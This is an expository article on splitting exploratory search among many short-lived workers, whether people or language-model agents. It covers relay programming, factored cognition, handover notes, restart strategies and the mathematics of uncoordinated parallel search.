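# Distributing exploratory search across many short-lived workers

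## The problem and its terms

In distributed exploratory search, many workers try to solve one problem together, each for a short time, when nobody can list the parts of the problem at the start. A worker is a person, a program or an instance of a language model that works for a limited time or with limited memory and then stops. A worker's budget is the time, actions or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) it may use before it stops. Versions of this arrangement appear in software that solves logic problems, crowdsourced science, brainstorming research and, more recently, teams of AI agents.

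Most work that people hand out in small portions differs from exploratory search because every subtask can be listed before anyone starts. If a company wants to check 1,000 files for an outdated copyright notice, a manager can list all the files in advance, and nothing found in file 12 changes what to do with file 700. With 1,000 workers, the job takes about as long as checking one file. *Break It Down*, by Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, gives a less obvious example. Ranking a large set of photographs is hard, but people can compare two at a time in spare moments, and many of these comparisons add up to a ranking. A hundred photographs give 4,950 possible pairs, and anyone can list them all without looking at a picture.

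Suppose that the same company has a program that crashes about once a week, and nobody knows why. A manager could list some things to try, such as checking the network code and the database code, but the question that reveals the cause may be whether the crash still happens with the clock set to another time zone. Someone would think to ask that only after the network and the database had turned out to be fine and the remaining crashes all fell near midnight. A task like this is exploratory, meaning that the useful subquestions appear only after attempts have failed, so no one can list them all in advance. *How we built our multi agent research system*, a June 2025 post by the AI company Anthropic, describes open-ended research in much the same way. The required steps are very hard to predict, and the process is path-dependent, meaning that each finding changes what is worth doing next.

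The two kinds overlap. Some parts of the crash hunt divide cleanly, such as running the program 200 times under different settings, and parallel workers help with those immediately. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends parallel agents (language models that use tools in a loop) for covering a larger search space than a single agent can. It also advises that giving an agent a separate context works best when its subtask is well defined. An exploratory task has few well-defined subtasks, at least early on.

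### A tree with 81 paths

A small example can introduce most of the terms. Suppose a puzzle takes four moves, each of which can be A, B or C. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 complete sequences, and only one of them, BACA, solves the puzzle. The sequences can be drawn as a search tree, in which three lines lead from the starting point to A, B and C, three more lead from each of these, and so on. The tree has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 positions beyond the start.

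A position such as BA is a partial solution. A branch is a partial solution and everything built on it, so the branch that opens with B holds 27 of the 81 complete sequences. The frontier is the set of partial solutions that a worker could extend next. Backtracking means leaving a branch and resuming from an earlier partial solution. The evaluator is whatever scores or checks a result, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a human judge. A dead end is a branch that someone has judged or proved unable to lead to a solution. The difference between judging and proving matters because a worker who wrongly judges branch B to be a dead end discards the answer.

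A single worker can search the tree in two standard orders. Depth-first search always extends the newest partial solution and backtracks only when it runs out of options, so it visits A, AA, AAA, AAAA, AAAB, AAAC and then AAB. If the worker takes the options alphabetically, it reaches BACA at the 52nd position, after spending 40 positions in the hopeless branch A. Breadth-first search covers every position at one depth before going deeper, so it visits A, B and C, then the nine pairs, and so on. It examines 39 partial solutions before the first complete sequence and reaches BACA at the 73rd position.

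The two orders also need different amounts of memory. The depth-first worker must store the current sequence and at most eight untried alternatives beside it. The breadth-first worker must keep track of 27 partial solutions after finishing the third level. Depth-first search uses less memory here, but on a tree with very long branches it can use up its whole budget exploring a bad opening.

Both orders improve sharply if the evaluator can judge partial solutions. If it can reject A on sight, the depth-first worker skips the 39 positions below A and finds BACA at the 13th position instead of the 52nd. Much of the skill in search lies in recognising dead ends close to the root. (The method called tree of thoughts applies the same scheme to a language model's partial lines of reasoning.)

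### What one worker remembers

Suppose a series of depth-first workers tries the puzzle, and each can look at only ten positions. The first gets as far as AABC. If it leaves no record, every later worker starts again at A and looks at the same ten positions, so none of them reaches BACA. If each worker instead records the last position it looked at, the second resumes at AAC and the sixth solves the puzzle.

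Four letters are enough for that handover only because the options are known and everyone takes them in the same order, so the last position implies all the earlier ones. The crash hunt has no such order, and the options emerge during the search. An engineer who has spent a week on the crash remembers what she tried, has an idea of why each attempt failed, and has some hunches about what is left.

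The reasons for failure are more useful than the list of failures. Suppose AAAA, AAAB and AAAC have all failed. The third move may have been bad, which rules out only those three sequences, or the opening A may have been bad, which rules out all 27 that start with A. The list of failures is the same in both cases. A worker uses hunches to pick from the frontier, and they are probably the hardest part to write down, because people often can't say why one option looks better than another.

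When the engineer leaves, the project loses all of this except what she has written down. Some of the loss is hard to prevent even with careful notes, because she can't always tell which failures will matter again. Had she stayed, she could have spoken up when a colleague proposed something that had failed the month before.

The shared record is the collection of notes, code, scores and failures that later or parallel workers can read. Suppose three depth-first workers start the puzzle at the same time. Without coordination, they all begin with A, go through the same positions and reach BACA together at the 52nd step. Two thirds of their work is duplicated effort, meaning work on something that another worker has already tried or is trying. If each worker first enters a claim in the record, reserving one opening move so that the others choose something else, the worker on branch B finishes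 at its 12th position. But claims add to the coordination cost, which is the time or tokens that workers spend on reading, writing and waiting for one another instead of searching. On a puzzle this small, that cost could easily exceed the saving.

To tell whether communication helps, researchers need a comparison without it. Best@k is the best result among k workers who do not communicate, and team@k is the result of k workers who communicate while they work. Psychologists who study brainstorming use a control like best@k, called the nominal group, in which people work alone and the experimenter pools their ideas afterwards.

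### Where the question comes from

Computer scientists have long studied search by many workers. The more specific question of whether workers with only minutes each can do the thinking of one person with weeks comes largely from AI safety research, particularly Paul Christiano's.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses how to train an AI system on tasks for which nobody can give good feedback. For example, people may badly misjudge which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and waiting to see how the systems turn out takes a decade. In the proposed method, Iterated Amplification, a person takes the hard question and asks several copies of the current AI system subquestions, such as what each design would cost, whom it would serve badly and what could go wrong. The person combines the answers into a better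 judgment than any one copy would have reached. Developers then train the system to give that judgment directly, and repeat the cycle with the improved copies. The method is appealing for safety because a person can follow each step, even when the whole is too large for anyone to check.

Christiano had described the limiting case in January 2016 in a short post, *Humans Consulting HCH*, which appeared again on the forum LessWrong under the username paulfchristiano (2018). In it, Hugh can consult a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so he consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. One commenter asked what this could achieve if each copy had one day to think and could ask ten questions, with ten levels of copies, for a total of about 1.1 billion person-days. paulfchristiano estimated that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to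 general relativity", at least if copies could pass around references to longer documents, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

Ought, a non-profit research group, set out to study with real people how well tasks can be divided among short-lived workers. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which the reader has 15 minutes and 100 assistants, each a very fast copy of the reader with 15 minutes of its own. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, there are 10,000 at the second level. The factored cognition hypothesis, in its strong form, is that any cognitive task can be split into self-contained subtasks that a person can do in about ten minutes without knowing the big picture. Ought also had a practical reason for wanting this to be true, because short, explicit steps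 leave a written trace that developers can use to train a model.

### Why exploration is a hard test

The transit example is a fairly easy case for the hypothesis, because any planner could list cost, ridership and risk as headings at the start. The published experiments are even easier cases. Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five small algorithmic tasks, and in place of a person they used a hand-written program that already contained the right way to divide each task. They say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world problems.

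One of the five tasks, finding the shortest path through a network, does involve some trial and error. The program repeatedly proposes a random neighbouring point as the next step and keeps it if it looks closer than the current candidate. This worked, but it took 24,000 calls to the dividing program, the most of any task. The program could also sample a point's neighbours at will and use distance to evaluate them, whereas the crash hunt has no set of options that can be sampled this way and no comparable evaluator.

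Proving a mathematical conjecture better illustrates the difficulty. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Vaniver imagines Hugh deciding that he could prove a conjecture if he had lemmas A, B and C. He passes each to a copy, which may ask for further lemmas. Vaniver points out that because information travels only up and down the tree, the copies might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times in different places. If an approach to lemma A fails for a reason that also rules out lemma C, the copy working on C has no way to find out. Hugh also has to choose A, B and C near the start, when he knows least about which lemmas are true or would help.

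Defenders of the hypothesis have some good replies. Hugh can read one answer before he writes the next question, which allows some exploration at each node. Christiano and colleagues also set a low standard. Copies may work one after another, so a task that is hard to do in parallel is no obstacle in principle, and ten copies that do only 10% better than one still provide a useful training signal. One could even count "work on this for ten minutes and write down all you have learned" as a good subtask, in which case every task can be split.

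That last reply seems to save the hypothesis by making it trivial. If any handover counts as a division, the remaining disagreement is about how much of each worker's budget goes into reading what came before, and how much of what matters gets preserved in writing. Early figures were not encouraging. In December 2018, Ought reported on seven one-hour online sessions, most of which gave participants about 90 seconds per subquestion. Reading-comprehension questions from a college entrance exam that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours when factored, a slowdown of at least sixfold. These were pilot sessions meant to work out the method, and from them Ought judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". However, reading-comprehension questions take little exploration because the whole text is provided. Ought's Relay experiment,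 in which people passed a single programming puzzle along in ten-minute turns, was closer to the harder case of exploratory search.

### People with minutes, models with finite context

One of the two kinds of short-lived worker that recur in the evidence is a person with only a few minutes, such as a volunteer or a participant in an experiment. Usually, either the organiser sets this limit or it depends on how much time a stranger will give.

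A language model has a built-in limit on how much text it can take into account at once, called its context window, and everything it has read and written during a task has to fit. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's explanation from November 2025 that long-running agents must work in discrete sessions, each beginning with no memory of the last. Larger windows postpone the problem, but the software engineer Osmani observes in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up, and that the quality of the work declines well before it does. He borrows Anthropic's comparison to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, where each new arrival remembers nothing of the shift before.

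The limit constrains some models more than others. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as its context limit approached, so engineers built resets into the surrounding software. It warns that such fixes become outdated as models improve. Results about short-lived model workers therefore depend partly on the models available at the time. People given ten minutes each change more slowly, but they differ far more from one another than copies of a model do, and they take their memories with them when they leave.

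## Passing one search from worker to worker in short turns

In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, later a co-author of the paper on Iterated Amplification, proposed a game called relay programming. A game master emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to make progress and then replies with the email that the second player receives. New players take turns this way until someone solves the problem. Shlegeris picked a problem that he thought he could probably solve in five hours but would make little progress on in ten minutes.

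He also sketched how the players might explore. Suppose the first player sees three possible approaches, A, B and C. She writes a stack of tasks at the top of the email, and later players work down it:

1. Investigate A and summarise how promising it is.
2. Investigate B and summarise how promising it is.
3. Investigate C and summarise how promising it is.
4. Read the three summaries and pursue the best approach. If it stops looking good, write down what happened and go back to the summaries.

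The last task is an instruction to backtrack. A player who has never thought about A can leave B and return to A, because the email holds the frontier that a lone programmer would keep in her head. If the stack runs out, the next player summarises the lessons so far and tries to start something new. But the scheme depends heavily on the summaries. Ten minutes may be too short to tell whether A is any good, and later players see little more than the verdict. Shlegeris expected turn length to matter a lot. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns much easier.

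### Ought's Relay experiment

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the game, which Ought ran with volunteers from September to November 2018. Players shared a Google document for notes and an editor for code. The first player saw only the problem, and after ten minutes the next player took over the document and editor. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need some mathematics and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The site checks answers automatically, so a relay ended when a player computed the right one.

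The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, and 25 of them had chains of more than five people. They solved four problems in 48 hours of total work. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours of solo work would be enough for 32 problems.

That comparison is unfair to the relay. The 48 hours come to 72 minutes per problem, or about seven turns, so many chains stopped at a point where a lone programmer might not have finished either. Ought also noted that some players could not have solved these problems alone. Most people played only a few turns, and players tend to need several to learn that their job is to improve the next player's position rather than to get as far as they can themselves. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with solo work, and they conclude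 only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. Ought began relays with regular teams to address some of these difficulties, but then set the project aside.

The individual chains are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built quickly on one another's work and had the answer after three attempts. Thirteen attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange produced an answer that was wrong by 0.00000001. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players and took nearly seven hours. Its program tracked digits with a row of true-or-false flags, and one line wrongly set the flag for a number's first digit to false. The bug was still there when the last player finished. By then the program was so large and complex that ten minutes was hardly enough to look for a mistake. A programmer who had written the whole program would at least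 have known which parts she had checked.

Other players got stuck on the notes. In a comment on the Relay post, one player remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The same player got furthest when someone had written down a step that made sense on its own. For example, one problem about primes needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could program in one turn.

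Players began putting labels in square brackets and striking through text to show their successors which parts to read and which to skip. On one problem, several players spent their turns cleaning up the document and writing out next steps. Ought lists several strategies that seemed to help, including planning the next player's turn, restating the problem in simpler terms and writing tests for parts of the program. Ought also recommends a task list that marks which tasks are ready and which are still too vague. It didn't measure the effect of any of these.

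Short turns do much less harm when someone has divided the work beforehand. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza gave 28 developers four-hour sessions on a small web service. Half worked alone from an ordinary list of issues. The others worked in groups of seven on short tasks, each with a description of one function and everything needed to work on it. They made their first contribution after 44 minutes, compared with 164 for the developers working alone, and their individual productivity was lower by a factor of only 1.3. Still, 44 minutes is longer than four Relay turns. The researchers also did not count the effort of designing the service and preparing the tasks, and in Relay that effort was much of the problem.

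### How reading uses up the turn

Suppose a turn lasts *T* minutes and every player adds notes that take *r* minutes to read. Player number *n* first reads what the *n* − 1 earlier players wrote, which leaves

*T* − *r*(*n* − 1)

minutes for the problem. With *T* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the second player has 9.5 useful minutes, the eleventh has 5 and the twenty-first has none. All of them together get 105 useful minutes, no matter how many more people join. A problem that needs two hours of work would defeat a thousand volunteers.

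The total useful work is roughly *T*²/2*r*, so 20-minute turns would give about four times as much (410 minutes) if players still wrote the same amount. That fits Shlegeris's guess about turn length.

Assuming that every player adds the same amount to the notes is pessimistic, since someone who spends most of a turn reading has less to report. Suppose instead that the notes grow in proportion to useful work, with ten minutes of work adding half a minute of reading. Each player then has 5% less useful time than the one before. Useful time never reaches zero, but the forty-first player has about 1.3 minutes, and the total across all players can't exceed 200 minutes.

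Condensing the notes removes this limit. If each turn again adds notes that take half a minute to read, and every sixth player only rewrites the notes until they take one minute to read, the next five players have 9, 8.5, 8, 7.5 and 7 useful minutes. That makes 40 useful minutes in every 60, while ten go to reading and ten to condensing, and the chain can continue for as long as people turn up. Condensing has to start early, because nobody can condense the notes in a single turn once they take ten minutes to read. Here the sixth player needs 3.5 minutes to read them and has 6.5 left to rewrite them. A reader of the Relay post proposed much the same rule, and a player replied that people had come up with it in at least one document, but neither could say how well it worked.

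The doubtful assumption is that one minute of notes will always be enough. If the search keeps producing useful findings, the condensed notes have to grow or leave some out. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, modelled the case where what must be learned keeps growing, for human knowledge in general. In his model, each generation needs more time to learn what the last one knew, until learning takes so much time that no further innovation is possible.

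### Chains of people that do improve

Some chains do much better than Ought's. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) put 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, knowing only which keys to use. Each player then edited the message inherited from the previous player and passed it on, with a bonus that depended partly on how the next player did. Later players won more levels and needed fewer steps. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives.

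Several things made this easier than Relay. Players were limited by lives rather than time, so reading the message didn't use up any of their budget. The messages also stayed short, with a median of two sentences in the first generation and six in the eighth. Players who did badly caused little lasting damage because they tended to edit the message less, so a chain in which one player failed the first level could recover completely with the next player.

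In chains that build a physical object, the object can replace the notes. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015) asked people to make baskets that would carry as much rice as possible. The baskets improved even in chains whose members could only examine earlier baskets, with no teaching or watching. Anyone can measure how much rice a basket holds, so a basket-maker with a bad predecessor would notice fairly soon. A half-finished Project Euler program has no comparable score, and 41 programmers did not notice that they had a bad predecessor.

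It is less clear that people should pass on explanations along with results. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes chains of five people who took turns moving weights on a wheel's spokes to make it roll faster down a track. Researchers disagree about whether such progress requires anyone to understand why a change works. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of this kind of experiment, cites evidence that it does not, and that selectively copying successful solutions can be enough. According to a comment on the Relay post, one study of tool use found that passing on a theory could make the next person do worse, perhaps because people stopped experimenting too soon. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports a similar effect in a computer model of learners who pass messages about games. When a game allowed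 more than one strategy but the message described only one, later generations sometimes neglected the others, and their scores occasionally dropped. In an exploratory search, a confident note about branch B could likewise lead later workers to neglect branch A.

### Notes written from notes

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) adapted the video-game experiment for language models, using 56 small text worlds. Each world's hidden rules fit into 300 characters. In one world, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must work out, among other things, that two of the lamps show the settings the dials need. An agent scores up to five marks per life. The layout changes between lives, so only the rules are worth passing on. Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played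 one life each and passed on a 300-character note.

All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives. Liu then varied what the agents and the writers of the notes could read. These are the average marks in lives five to eight for one strong model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where its chain lost the most:

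| What the agent plays from | What the writer of the note has read | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300-character note | Previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| 300-character note | Full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| Full record of earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own history of all lives | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had done the work, so changing workers did not itself reduce performance. Condensing the record once lowered the score by about 0.8 marks, and repeatedly condensing the previous note lowered it by another 1.8. Writing each note from the full record instead recovered 70% of the loss for this model and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for a weaker model, which was also worse at summarising a full record.

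Liu's explanation is that some rules take several lives to see. An agent that notices a lamp go dim may not realize that this matters and so leave it out of the note. A later agent that sees the rest of the pattern then has nothing to compare it with. Similarly, in the crash hunt, few people would keep the times of the crashes in a short summary before anyone suspected the clock.

The notes support this account. GPT-6.1 Sol kept a correctly stated fact in the next note 89% of the time, but added a missing one only 14% of the time. Asking the writer to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, made little difference. Allowing longer notes, of 1,500 characters, raised the ordinary chain's score from 1.65 marks to 3.83, probably because the notes could include raw observations as well as conclusions.

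Ought's players could not have used Liu's remedy for long, because whoever writes the note has to read the entire record, which soon takes more than ten minutes. A language model reads much faster, and its successor still gets a short note. But Liu's records covered only eight lives of at most 60 moves each, and the record of a long project would eventually exceed a model's context window. Nobody has yet tested people in these worlds, so the success of the video-game chains doesn't show that people write better notes than models do.

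### Agents that restart from progress files

Software engineers already use such relays when a task is too long for one context window. An agent writes its progress to a file, and a fresh agent starts from that file and the code.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much such notes help on real programming tasks. They interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 tasks and had a second agent continue from the same half-edited code. When both agents ran the same model, a successor with only the code needed a median of 99 steps, counting both actions and tool results. With a written summary from its predecessor it needed 53, and with the complete log 41. The log made the opening prompt about nine times as long as the summary did, but the successor read half as many tokens in total as one with no notes, because it had less to rediscover. The reading-time calculation above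 omits this later work that notes save.

Notes reduced the successor's effort more than they improved its success rate. The share of solved tasks rose from 46.4% to 51.4% with the summary, and KC and Budathoki found a statistically significant gain from notes for only one of the three successor models. They also tested only one handover, so the losses that Liu found in repeated summaries could not accumulate.

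Engineers disagree about how often an agent should restart. The usual alternative to restarting is compaction, where the software summarises the earlier conversation and the same agent continues. Compaction alone did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, so engineers at Anthropic switched to fresh agents and gave each one a structured file of the current state and next steps, which took more tokens and time. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, so they went back to one continuous session with compaction.

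*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that run for tens of hours. Even with compaction, they often fell into idle loops after a few hours. Its authors restart each agent every hour and, five minutes before each restart, send it a message to update its memory files. They expect to need these restarts less as models improve.

The instructions for writing the file may matter more in practice than in Liu's worlds. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, reports that a plain request to summarise the context led to poor continuations, while a chronological account with snippets of code worked better. This is the developers' experience, not a measured result. The snippets may help because, like Liu's longer notes, they preserve some of the raw material.

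Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that stores every event of a session in a log outside the context window, because it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. An agent can start from a short summary and look up the original events when something seems to be missing, such as what happened just before a particular action.

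## Duplicated effort among workers who do not communicate

An organiser can avoid the losses of a handover by having many workers start the same problem from the beginning, each using its whole budget alone. The organiser then keeps the best result. No worker spends time reading another's notes or inherits another's bugs. However, workers who can't see one another may all try the same thing.

### What each extra attempt adds

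Suppose each attempt solves the problem with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each worker independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten workers, 64% with 20 and 99.4% with 100. The second ten add less than the first ten because some of their successes come when one of the first ten also succeeds.

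Researchers rarely know *p*, so they estimate best@k from a pool of solo attempts. If *s* of *n* attempts succeeded, they work out how often a random selection of *k* attempts from the pool would contain at least one success. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, there are C(*n* − *s*, *k*) ways to choose only failures, and the estimate is

best@k = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

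Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, used this formula on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 64 solo attempts at each of 25 games. On one game it succeeded six times (9.4%), which gives a best@3 of 25.9% and a best@5 of 39.9%. The formula is not very informative when successes are very rare. If all 64 attempts fail, it gives zero for every *k*, yet a worker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 64 times in a row about half the time.

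The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. The figures from Park and colleagues imply eight successes in 1,600 solo attempts over all the games, or 0.5%. If every attempt at every game had an independent 0.5% chance, 33 workers would solve a game about 15% of the time. The actual best@33 was 8.1%, because all eight successes came from three games and every attempt at the other 22 failed. The attempts are correlated, in that one failure at a game makes the next more likely, so repeating them helps less than their average success rate suggests.

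On many tasks, attempts get a score rather than a pass or fail. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run picked at random averages 5.4, and the better of two runs averages 7.1. Continuing the calculation gives 8.0 for the best of three, 8.6 for the best of four and 9 for the best of all five. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score among ten workers is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, rising to about 2.5 for 100 workers and 3.2 for 1,000.

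Wang and colleagues also ran about 100 solo agents on each of 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. Fifty agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. How much scores vary between runs matters as much as their average. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, scored high on these tasks, but its scores varied little, so running it again added little improvement.

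### When starting again beats continuing

Forgetting everything is an advantage for a worker in some searches, though it has been a disadvantage in those discussed so far. Gomes, Selman, Crato and Kautz studied this in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), using programs that search by backtracking and choose at random between options that look about equally good. In one task, the program had to complete a partly filled table so that every symbol appeared exactly once in each row and column, as in a sudoku without the boxes. They ran it 10,000 times on the same table. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs succeeded within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not found a solution after a million.

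Running times like these are called heavy-tailed. The chance that a run takes longer than *x* falls only as fast as 1/*x*ᵅ, where α is less than 2, which is much slower than under a normal distribution. If α is below 1, the theoretical mean is infinite, and the average of the measured times keeps fluctuating no matter how many runs the experimenter adds.

Gomes and colleagues suggest that a few critical choices largely determine the rest of the solution. In scheduling, for example, once a few awkward tasks are placed, the positions of the others often follow. A run that makes the critical choices correctly at the start finishes almost at once, but a run that gets one wrong can spend a very long time searching the options below it, like the alphabetical worker in the four-letter puzzle who examined all 40 positions in branch A.

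The remedy is to give up early and start again with new random choices. Suppose one run in ten takes an hour and the others take 1,000 hours. A worker that always finishes its run needs about 900 hours on average, while one that restarts after every hour needs ten hours on average. Ten workers with an hour each could make the same attempts one after another without passing on notes. If all ten start together, there is a 65% chance that at least one finishes within the hour.

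In one of the experiments, a program with 300 backtracks to spend failed to complete a table about 70% of the time. When it restarted after every four backtracks, it failed about 0.01% of the time. The cutoff has to suit the problem, though. These are the average numbers of backtracks, including all failed runs, that a program needed to solve a planning problem about moving packages by truck and aeroplane:

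| Backtracks before restarting | Share of runs that succeed | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With the best cutoff, more than 99% of runs fail. A cutoff a quarter as long multiplies the total work by 79, while one about 16 times as long multiplies it by only seven. If the best cutoff for the workers is uncertain, erring somewhat long is probably safer here.

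Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that when the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart every run after the same fixed cutoff. For cases where the distribution is unknown, they devised a universal schedule with runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Each pair of runs of the same length is followed by one twice as long. The schedule protects against a very bad cutoff, but Gomes and colleagues found that in practice it often took too long to reach useful run lengths.

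Restarts don't always help much. They cut the time only from 30 minutes to 23 on a block-stacking puzzle whose running times showed no heavy tail. They also can't help when even a lucky run takes longer than a worker's whole budget, such as when a program takes two hours to write and each worker has ten minutes.

### How many different things do they try?

A restart is useful only if the next run does something different. Suppose there are *M* options, and each of *N* workers picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. One worker misses a given option with probability 1 − 1/*M*, and all *N* miss it with probability (1 − 1/*M*)ᴺ. Adding up over the *M* options, the expected number that somebody tries is

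*M*(1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ᴺ).

If 100 workers each pick one of 100 options uniformly at random, without communicating, they try 63.4 different options on average. About 37 options go untried, and about 37 workers repeat an option that another worker has already tried. Trying 95 of the options on average would take 299 workers.

People and models also favour some options over others. Suppose that each of the 100 workers picks the same favourite half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other 99 options. Each worker then picks any particular one of those 99 with probability 0.5/99, so about 39 of them get tried. Including the favourite, the workers try about 40 options, and about 60 workers add nothing new, although each may have chosen sensibly given what it knew.

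Whether this is wasteful depends partly on how good the favourite is. If it is the right answer half the time, the 100 workers find the answer about 70% of the time, compared with 63% if they choose evenly. *Parallel Search with no Coordination* (Korman and Rodeh, 2017) gives a rule for calculating the best probability of choosing each option when workers can't communicate. Under that rule, each worker in this example should choose the favourite only about 5% of the time. That is enough to make it almost certain that at least one of the 100 tries it, while the others spread out, and the group finds the answer 81% of the time. A worker on its own should always try the favourite first, but this works quite badly for 100 identical workers because they all try the same option.

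### Theorems about searching without communication

Workers who choose at random do reasonably well if they can try more than once. When each of the 100 workers makes a second choice, avoiding its own first one, the expected number of options tried rises from 63 to 87. On average, the group finds the right option after about 1.6 tries per worker, compared with one try each if someone had assigned the options.

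Korman and Rodeh calculate how large this disadvantage can get. In their model, a treasure lies in one of many boxes, and *k* searchers each open one box at a time. If all *M* boxes are equally likely, the best rule for searchers who can't communicate is to pick at random among the boxes they haven't opened themselves. After *t* tries, one searcher has missed a particular box with probability 1 − *t*/*M*, and all *k* have missed it with probability (1 − *t*/*M*)ᵏ. Summing over *t* gives an average search time of about *M*/(*k* + 1), while searchers who divide the boxes between them take about *M*/(2*k*). With many searchers and many more boxes, searching without coordination takes about twice as long.

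The disadvantage grows to a factor of about four if the searchers know which boxes are more likely but not by how much. The earlier *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh, 2015) considers a similar case, in which an adversary hides the treasure somewhere in an endless ordered list of boxes. Without coordination, *k* searchers can be faster than a single searcher opening the boxes in order by a factor of at most (*k*/4)(1 + 1/*k*)², which is 9/8 for two searchers, 4/3 for three and about 25 for 100. The proof covers every possible method, including randomized ones.

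In the method that achieves these results, each of 100 searchers opens two random boxes among the first 101, then two among the first 202, then two among the first 303, and so on, never opening the same box twice. Korman and Rodeh also analyse a version for searchers who remember how long they have been searching but not which boxes they have opened. This version is almost as fast for large groups.

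Searchers who don't coordinate are also hard to disrupt. If the organiser gives searcher 1 the boxes 1, 101, 201 and so on, and that searcher crashes, the group may never find the treasure. If ten out of 100 random searchers crash, the rest work as well as a group of 90 would. Fraigniaud and colleagues show that the searchers can also use somewhat different orders for the boxes without losing speed in the long run.

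When searchers have to travel between options, their speed can depend on whether they know how many of them are searching. *The ANTS Problem* (Feinerman and Korman, 2017) considers *k* ants that leave a nest to look for food at an unknown distance *D* on a grid and can't communicate once they have left. Even perfectly coordinated ants would need time on the order of *D* + *D*²/*k*, because one of them has to walk the distance and together they have to cover roughly *D*² points. Ants that choose their routes at random can match this up to a constant factor if they know *k* to within a factor of two. If they know nothing about *k*, they are slower by a factor that at best grows slightly faster than the logarithm of *k*. The number matters because a lone ant has to search thoroughly near the nest, whereas one of a thousand can leave most of that to others and go further out.

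These results suggest that independent search wastes fairly little effort, but they all assume a fixed set of places to look and searchers who recognise the answer when they reach it. The engineers looking for the cause of a weekly crash have no such fixed set. The results also assume that the searchers' random choices are independent, which is often badly wrong for copies of a language model.

### How alike language model workers are

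Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several groups in which agents made nearly the same choices. In one experiment, 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game. Each could create a branch (a separate working copy of the code), and 18 of them named theirs "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, over half built either compilers or ray tracers, which draw images by simulating light. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

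Anthropic attributes this to the similarity of the agents. Agents with the same model, surrounding software and context tend to act alike, even when they have a huge range of options. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents come from different developers and start with different information.

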